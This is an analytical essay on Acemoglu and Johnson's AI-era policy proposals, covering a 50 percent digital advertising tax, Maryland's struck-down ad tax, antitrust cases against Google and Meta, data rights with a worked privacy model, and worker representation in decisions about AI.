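Acemoglu and Johnson propose a flat 50 percent tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. The tax would at first cover only revenue from the United States, and would exclude subscriptions and pay-per-view. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can easily move profits to tax havens. They compare the tax to cigarette taxes and say its purpose is to change how platforms do business, not to raise money.

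A company with $2 billion in digital advertising revenue would pay half of the $1.5 billion above the $500 million threshold, which is $750 million, or 37.5 percent of that revenue. If its profit margin were 20 percent, it would go from a profit of $400 million to a loss of $350 million unless it raised its prices or found other income. A tax on profits could not turn a profit into a loss. The tax would put the most pressure to change on companies with low margins, which are not necessarily those that do the most harm.

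The economist Paul Romer, who wants large platforms to break up, proposed a graduated tax in 2021 that starts at $5 billion of advertising revenue. If a company with $20 billion of advertising revenue split into five equal parts, each part would have $4 billion and owe nothing under Romer's tax. Under Acemoglu and Johnson's flat tax, the undivided company would owe $9.75 billion and the five parts would together owe $8.75 billion, so splitting would save little. Acemoglu and Johnson designed their tax this way because they object to the advertising itself and think smaller platforms can do the same damage. The two taxes are closer for the largest companies. On 2021 figures, Romer's plan would have taken 30 to 40 percent of Facebook's and Google's advertising revenue overall, but around 60 percent of each extra dollar.

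Johnson also told the news agency AFP that the tax would raise about $200 billion for the United States, some of which Congress could spend on mental health (Le Moel 2024, *Are tech billionaires hijacking our future?*). If he meant $200 billion a year, the figure is too high. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry group, put American internet advertising revenue at about $259 billion in 2024, and a 50 percent tax on all of it would raise about $130 billion. The tax would also raise less if it succeeded in reducing digital advertising, so Congress could not rely on it to pay for a permanent program.

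### News outlets, poorer users and AI assistants

Acemoglu and Johnson also want to discourage smaller media organizations from manipulating their readers, and they name the New York Times. But the New York Times Company reported about $342 million of digital advertising revenue in 2024, which is below the $500 million threshold, so it would have paid no tax. That revenue grew by about 17 percent in the first nine months of 2025 from a year earlier. At this pace it would pass the threshold in 2027, and the company would then owe less than $30 million. Either the threshold is too high for this purpose or the New York Times is a poor example.

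The threshold exempts most news outlets from the tax, but they could still lose money. Many of them sell advertising space through Google, which collects the advertiser's payment and passes most of it on. Acemoglu and Johnson do not say whether Google could subtract the publisher's share before calculating the tax. If it could not, it would probably pay publishers less. However, advertisers might move some spending from taxed platforms to outlets below the threshold.

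The tax's effect on poorer users is a harder problem. *Online Advertising is a Regrettable Necessity* (2024) warns of the dangers of putting the web behind paywalls. Meta earned roughly $19 a month from each Facebook user in the United States and Canada in 2023. Many people could pay that, but some could not, and they would lose contact with friends who stayed. Wikipedia shows that a large service can be free without advertising. Acemoglu and Johnson would also leave untaxed a company that offers some free content alongside a paid subscription, but neither example is a social network with billions of users. A platform might also keep its free version and show more ads to the people who cannot afford the paid one.

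The tax also treats all digital ads alike. An ad for tents beside an article about camping needs no personal data, but it would face the same rate as one aimed at an insecure teenager. Acemoglu and Johnson admit they do not know how much revenue comes from individualized ads. A lower rate for ads that use no personal data would fit their argument better, though it would be harder to enforce.

AI assistants that carry ads would fall under the tax. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and the proposal would tax its American advertising revenue above $500 million at 50 percent, but not its subscription revenue. A company could instead take a commission whenever a user buys something its assistant recommends. This would give the company just as much reason to steer the user, but the tax might not cover commissions because Acemoglu and Johnson would apply it only to advertising revenue.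 Congress would need to decide early whether a paid recommendation counts as an advertisement.

It is also unclear how much harm ads in AI assistants do. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI service that can answer each question with or without an ad. In the model, the more profitable choice is also better for society unless the difference in revenue is small. But the model counts the company's income as part of social welfare, so a large enough profit outweighs any loss to users. The result is therefore a weak argument against a tax meant to protect users.

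### Maryland and the taxes abroad

In 2021, Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising. It applied to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and $1 million in digital advertising revenue from Maryland. The rate rose with worldwide revenue, from 2.5 to 10 percent. The state expected about $250 million a year for its schools, according to ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026).

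In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative agency that hears tax appeals, ruled against the state's digital advertising tax in cases brought by Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock. It found that the tax conflicted with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that bars states from taxing online commerce if they do not tax similar offline commerce. Maryland did not generally tax billboards or print advertising. The state's expert argued that digital advertising was a different business, but the court thought all advertising had the same purpose. The court also objected that two companies each earning $10 million from advertising in Maryland could owe $250,000 or $1 million, depending on how much they earned in the rest of the world.

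Maryland appealed the ruling in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). The ruling does not bind Illinois, Utah and Washington, which have recently passed similar taxes, but Utah and Washington already face their own lawsuits, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

A federal tax would avoid most of these problems, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the limits on taxing business from other states restrict states, not Congress. The First Amendment would still apply. Maryland exempted news organizations, and the court held that this made the tax depend on what a company published. Acemoglu and Johnson propose no such exemption, so their tax would avoid that objection. But in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax that applied only to the advertising revenue of newspapers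 with a large circulation. A tax that Congress openly designed to discourage manipulative media would invite a similar challenge.

The small-business lobby NFIB warned in *Digital Ad Tax passes Maryland General Assembly* (2021) that small businesses would bear much of the cost of Maryland's tax through higher advertising prices. The legislature tried to hide who would pay by forbidding companies to list the tax as a separate charge on their bills, but a federal appeals court threw out that ban in August 2025, according to the order in Maryland Tax Court's *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026). Search Engine Land reported that Google had already added a fee to advertisers' invoices in Europe to cover a digital tax.

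A tax meant to reduce advertising can still work if platforms raise their prices, because higher prices give advertisers a reason to buy less. But experience with rates of 2 to 10 percent is a poor guide to the effects of a 50 percent rate. A platform would have to double its prices to keep the same income after a 50 percent tax. Many advertisers would leave before prices rose that far, including small shops that have no cheaper way to find customers.

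Other countries mostly tax a broader range of digital services at low rates. France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019 and Britain a 2 percent tax in 2020. Austria's 5 percent tax, also from 2020, is closer to the American proposal because it covers only online advertising. The United States regards such taxes as discrimination against its companies and has repeatedly threatened tariffs. India abolished its 6 percent levy on online advertising in April 2025 during trade negotiations with Washington. Canada dropped its digital services tax that June, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain kept its tax under its May 2025 trade deal with the United States.

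Acemoglu and Johnson hoped that if the United States taxed digital advertising, other democracies would do the same. They expected those countries to be willing because most of the companies affected are American, and they were probably right about that willingness. The American government has been the obstacle to such taxes abroad, but it would find it hard to object to foreign taxes modeled on its own.

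### Breaking up large firms

The case for antitrust action is more closely tied to the direction of AI than the case for the tax. If the likely buyers are Google and Meta, a founder who hopes to sell the business will probably build a better way to target ads rather than a tool for nurses. A few companies can thus influence what hundreds of others build. They can also buy a competitor to close it. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in 2021 that 5 to 7 percent of acquisitions in the drug industry had this purpose, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

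OpenAI and Anthropic complicate this argument, since both became leading developers without being bought by an older technology company. But they depended on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for money and computing power, so the older companies may still have influenced them. In his testimony, Acemoglu preferred a market with open-source models and many small providers, but he called it "not a panacea". He put antitrust last among his six ideas and said only that it "may be important".

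Acemoglu and Johnson write that if Meta were split into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and all three kept the same business model, the effects on mental health, misinformation and extremism would be similar. The three companies might even compete harder for attention. A break-up therefore makes more sense together with the advertising tax, or as a way to let more people decide what AI is for.

American courts have so far been reluctant to order the breakup of large technology firms. The Federal Trade Commission wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the commission had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed in January 2026.

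Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but in September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The ban on exclusive contracts could matter for AI because it stops Google from paying phone makers to shut out rival assistants, but it doesn't make those assistants more useful to workers.

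In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. The Justice Department asked her to order the sale of Google's ad exchange, and she heard closing arguments on the remedy that November. More competition in these markets could lower Google's fees and leave publishers with more of what advertisers pay. That would help news outlets by making digital advertising more profitable for them, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson want their tax to make it less profitable.

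## Rights over data and a say for workers

Rights over data would change what technology companies pay for. AI companies train models on books, pictures and records of people at work, and have mostly paid nothing to the people who produced this material. Acemoglu has supported two kinds of rights over it, for different reasons.

In his 2023 testimony, Acemoglu suggested that Congress give workers and citizens property rights over their data, so that companies would have to buy it. He argued that free data discourages companies from investing in better data. If they had to pay anyway, they might commission better data, such as careful records of how good electricians trace faults. He also hoped that a data market would weaken business models built on capturing attention.

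The 2026 paper is about what Acemoglu and colleagues call "expertise theft". They mean scraping the work of writers, artists and translators, and training AI on employees' performance, which can make those employees replaceable. They compare this to Napster, the file-sharing service that let people copy music without paying musicians. They argue that creators are owed something, though they do not call all AI training theft. They want workers to have control over their expertise and a continued reason to acquire it. Acemoglu and Autor were still discussing the older idea of data property rights in April 2026, in a conversation with Jon Stewart, according to The Singju Post (2026).

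Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a customer-service tool that learned from the conversations of a company's best agents but hardly improved those agents' own work, so they asked whether companies should pay workers for such data. A right to payment would have helped the best agents, but a right to refuse to share their data would have let them keep the tool from beginners. Acemoglu and colleagues want to lower that kind of barrier in licensing, and they do not say which of the two rights they prefer.

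California passed a narrow protection of this kind for performers in 2024. A contract that lets a studio replace a performer's work with a digital copy of them is unenforceable unless it describes the intended uses or the performer was represented by a lawyer or union. Few other workers have similar protection.

### How one person's sale lowers another's price

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) had identified a flaw in individual data ownership before the testimony, in *Too Much Data*. Data about one person often reveals something about other people, so anyone who sells their own data also gives away some of others' privacy.

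Suppose a platform would pay $60 to know everything relevant about Ana and another $60 to know the same about Ben, while each of them would pay $120 to prevent this. They are so alike that a record from either one reveals equally much about both. Because records are imprecise, one record removes half of the platform's uncertainty about each of them, and two records remove two thirds.

Ana values her privacy at $120. If Ben keeps his record private, selling hers costs her half of that, so she wants at least $60. If Ben sells, the platform already knows half of what there is to know about Ana from his record. Hers adds only another sixth, so she will accept $20. The same is true for Ben, so the platform can get both records by offering each of them $20. It pays $40 for information worth $80, a gain of $40. Ana and Ben each lose $80 worth of privacy and receive $20, so together they are $120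 worse off.

In general, if v is the value each person puts on complete privacy and ρ is the correlation between their characteristics, the price of each record is

v(2 − ρ²)² / [2(4 − ρ²)].

The price of data falls from v/2 when the two people have nothing in common to v/6 when they are identical, so a low price is poor evidence that people do not care about privacy.

Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. In their 2022 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues find that under some conditions people would be better off overall if nobody could sell data. This is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's call a year later for "well-functioning data markets", because a property right would leave one person free to sell information about another. The 2022 paper proposes other remedies. Taxing each person's data at a different rate would work in theory but is impractical,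 and a uniform tax helps only in some cases. The most original proposal is an intermediary that removes what each person's data reveals about others before passing the data on.

Other economists are more hopeful about individual ownership. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argued in 2020 that many companies can use the same data at once, and that consumers who own their data would sell it more widely than companies that hoard it. Their argument is strongest for data that does little harm when shared, such as driving records that improve self-driving cars.

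The 2022 model is about privacy, but similar reasoning applies to skills. If one experienced electrician lets an employer record how he works, an AI trained on the recordings may learn most of what his colleagues know. That would reduce the value of their recordings, and perhaps of their labor.

### Bargaining over data together

At $20 each, Ana and Ben could also both refuse, since neither would sell at that price if the other refused. The model assumes that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. If they could sell only as a pair, they would want at least $160 for their lost privacy, and the platform would not buy their data.

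Bargaining together does not always prevent a sale. If each person valued privacy at only $30, the platform could buy their records separately for $5 each. If they bargained as a pair, they would lose $40 worth of privacy by selling, but the information would still be worth $80 to the platform, so they would sell for a price between $40 and $80.

The 2022 paper does not propose collective bargaining over data, but its mathematics supports the idea. In his testimony, Acemoglu cited a 2018 article by Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, who wanted organizations to negotiate over data on behalf of their members. This is difficult in practice because companies can buy data from people outside the group. The more alike people's data is, the fewer sellers a company needs, so the people who most need to bargain together are also the easiest to undercut. Companies can also use data they already have or get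 it from abroad.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because freelance translators who agree on a minimum price risk breaking it, whereas employees may bargain together under American labor law. High prices for data could also protect the largest AI companies, which can afford them, from smaller competitors. And the payments to individuals might be small. If AI companies paid $10 billion a year for personal data, an equal split among some 260 million American adults would give each less than $40. Bargaining looks more promising for small groups with rare knowledge and for employees who already have a union.

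### What American courts have decided

Courts have dealt with AI training mainly through fair use, the rule that allows some copying of protected work without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies' training on books was fair use. William Alsup found that Anthropic had trained its models lawfully but had broken the law by downloading millions of books from pirate websites. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on protected work without permission would often be illegal.

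Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The money compensates for piracy and does not set a price for training. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan and train on books it had bought, so under his ruling a company may owe an author no more than the price of a copy.

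Creators did better in September 2026, when the Third Circuit issued the first federal appeals ruling on AI training and fair use, reported in Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had used material derived from Westlaw's summaries of legal points to build a competing search tool, and the court found that it had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for treating the summaries as copyrightable.

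The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. They distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, the Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the ruling does not settle whether companies may train chatbots on books. It mainly helps copyright owners whose material a direct competitor has used.

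These cases do little for most employees. Under American law, an employer usually owns the copyright in what its employees write at work, and copyright does not protect a skill. A call-center agent whose conversations are used to train a replacement has no claim under any of these rulings. Protecting that agent would require a new law or a union contract.

### What worker voice would change

Worker voice means institutions through which employees influence which technology their employer adopts and how it is used. Acemoglu and colleagues give it one paragraph in the 2026 paper. They write that "institutional mechanisms" for worker input could be valuable but do not name one. They say unions and other groups can explain what workers need and press for legal protection. Their only example is updating health and safety rules to limit poorly tested AI, including AI used for intrusive monitoring.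 They do not say whether employers should have to consult workers, bargain with them or get their consent, which matters because an employer can ignore workers it only has to consult.

The case for limiting surveillance is clearer. Acemoglu told the Senate that intensive monitoring harms workers and adds little to productivity. If so, limiting it would make workers better off without reducing output much. He suggested putting the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, in charge of limiting it.

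However, the Government Accountability Office found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop and issue the standards it released between 1981 and 2010. OSHA would also have to distinguish a camera that alerts a drowsy truck driver from one that counts bathroom breaks. In 2021, California took a narrower approach for warehouses, requiring employers to disclose their work quotas and banning quotas that keep people from taking breaks. A rule like this can limit the harm from monitoring without requiring regulators to decide which software is acceptable.

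Unions could influence technology more directly, but only about 10 percent of American workers, and about 6 percent of those in the private sector, belong to one. Employers must bargain with a union over pay and working conditions, but they often dispute whether this duty covers the decision to adopt a new technology or only its effects on workers.

The Hollywood writers' contract of 2023, which ran until May 2026, shows what a strong union can get. After a 148-day strike, the studios agreed that AI could not count as a writer and that its output could not count as source material, so they could not pay a human writer less for adapting it. A studio had to tell writers if it gave them AI-generated text. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not require them to.

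The contract did not settle whether AI could be trained on scripts, and the union only reserved the right to argue that such training was prohibited. The contract also could not protect writers from a shrinking industry. Television writing jobs fell by about 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, partly because of the strike and partly because studios ordered fewer shows. Screenwriters also have unusual bargaining power, because one union covers nearly all of them and can stop production. Most call-center agents lack that power and could not win such terms.

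### Evidence on worker representation

In Germany, employees in workplaces with at least five workers can elect a works council, which represents them to management. The employer needs the council's agreement, or an arbitration board's ruling, to introduce technology that monitors employees. Since 2021 it has also been easier for the council to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it assesses AI.

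The best evidence on representation comes from German company boards. Until August 1994, workers in most German stock corporations chose a third of the board. A reform then abolished this rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom*, by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), compares corporations founded shortly before and after the reform. It uses companies of another legal form, which the reform did not affect, to account for other differences between older and newer companies.

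Jäger and his co-authors found that companies with workers on the board had more capital, both in total and per worker. This contradicts economists' long-standing worry that owners will invest less if workers can demand a share of the returns. The companies also outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled workers. But they did not pay higher wages for comparable workers, and the share of income going to capital rose, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson want labor's share to rise.

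Studies from other European countries also find modest effects. Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that Norwegian companies with workers on the board paid more, but that this was because they were larger and more unionized. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 law that gave workers in Finnish companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. The law slightly increased productivity and capital per worker and had at most small effects on wages and job quality.

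The evidence on automation itself is weaker. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini examined more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots. In Germany, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that workplaces with works councils had less digital technology on average, but that councils seemed to encourage it where many jobs were physically demanding. Both findings are correlations, so they do not establish that representation caused the differences. The German pattern is consistent with workers welcoming machines that reduce physical strain but resisting those that threaten their jobs.

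### When workers block useful technology

Minority board seats give workers only mild influence, while a more powerful union may block a technology. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation. Their new contract kept limits on fully automated equipment and tied new semi-automated cranes to extra jobs. This protected the dockworkers, but customers pay for slower ports, and people who might have found work in a more efficient shipping industry had no say in the contract.

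Acemoglu and colleagues recognize parts of this problem, writing that workers may resist even pro-worker tools that require them to learn new skills, and that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it. A stronger union could therefore speed up the automation it opposes, unless it also had a say over the technology.

The case for giving workers influence rests largely on British history. In his testimony, Acemoglu said that the first century of the Industrial Revolution was awful for workers, who had almost no protection while factory owners used machines to replace and control them. After about 1850, technology began to make workers more productive and give them larger roles. Over the following decades, unions became legal, more people got the vote and Parliament abolished laws that made it hard to quit a job. These changes coincided with mass education and better public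 health, so it is hard to tell how much unions did to redirect technology. The history is a good argument against leaving workers powerless, but it is weak evidence on whether they should be able to veto a particular machine. A duty to bargain over how an employer uses AI, with arbitration when talks fail, would be less likely than a veto to block its use altogether.

### Who should decide what AI is for

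Acemoglu's argument for giving workers a say is part of a larger one about democracy. In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026), he calls for "working-class liberalism", a politics centered on jobs, public services and shared prosperity. According to ProMarket, he argues in the book that computers mainly helped the college-educated, who then grew apart from other Americans and became less able to understand their problems. If he is right, the people who build AI may know little about many of the jobs it will change.

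In *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026), Acemoglu calls union participation "a very important form of local governance" and says that top-down solutions to all of society's problems will not work. Yet most of the nine policy directions are tasks for the federal government, and worker voice, the one that would give people the most direct say, is among the least developed.

Acemoglu applied the argument to AI in October 2026, when he posted daily questions about it on Twitter. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects them with Gans's replies. Acemoglu wrote that if AI will shape the future of a democratic society, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide". He considered four reasons to leave the decision to experts: politics is too polarized, citizens do not understand AI, competition keeps the labs in check, and the labs' leaders are ethical. He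 found much of this unconvincing, and replied to the point about polarization that big decisions can sometimes bring a divided society together.

Gans, who had already criticized the idea of pro-worker AI, agreed that people in AI labs impose their own preferences on everyone else. Acemoglu had suggested keeping AI within safe domains, because systems trained to pursue badly specified goals may do harm. Gans's main worry was that this was "anti-experimentation" and would leave discovery to a few. He would rather let people use AI and deal with problems as they appear. He admitted he was biased, because he thought a cautious regulator would surely have banned his own AI startup.

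His objection is strong against rules that require approval before anyone tries a new use. It is weaker against most of the proposals for workers, since a company can experiment freely and still pay for the data it uses or negotiate over surveillance. Acemoglu also values experimentation and gives it as a reason to prefer democracy. They disagree mainly about who may experiment and who bears the harm when an experiment goes wrong. Someone who loses a job to a failed AI system may get little benefit from what the company learned.

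Elections are an imprecise way to steer a technology, and Acemoglu has offered few details on what would supplement them. In his testimony he pointed to Taiwan, which uses digital tools to collect citizens' views on public policy. In 2015, Taiwan used these tools to find points of agreement on how to regulate Uber. The results were only advisory, but a similar process could let nurses and patients say what they want from AI before Medicare decides what to pay for.

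Critics on the left share many of Acemoglu's aims but doubt that he has explained how workers would get the power to achieve them. *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, defends him against The Economist but calls his proposals "all too vague". A Jacobin review, *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), agrees that institutions matter but asks for a fuller account of class and worker organization, and of how people create institutions and whose power they protect. The British think tank IPPR makes rebuilding worker power the starting point of its own AI program and proposes national policies to achieve this.

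The criticism is fair to the 2026 paper, which proposes that government give workers a voice but doesn't explain why politicians would do so against the wishes of wealthy companies. Acemoglu's answer in the book is a broad political coalition, which he admits would be hard to build. He told Yascha Mounk that companies in the postwar years had to pay well because they needed more workers and the law kept them from coercing anyone. If AI makes many workers unnecessary, a strike will no longer hurt their employers. This suggests that workers who want a say over AI will find it easier to win one while their employers still need them, as the screenwriters did in 2023.
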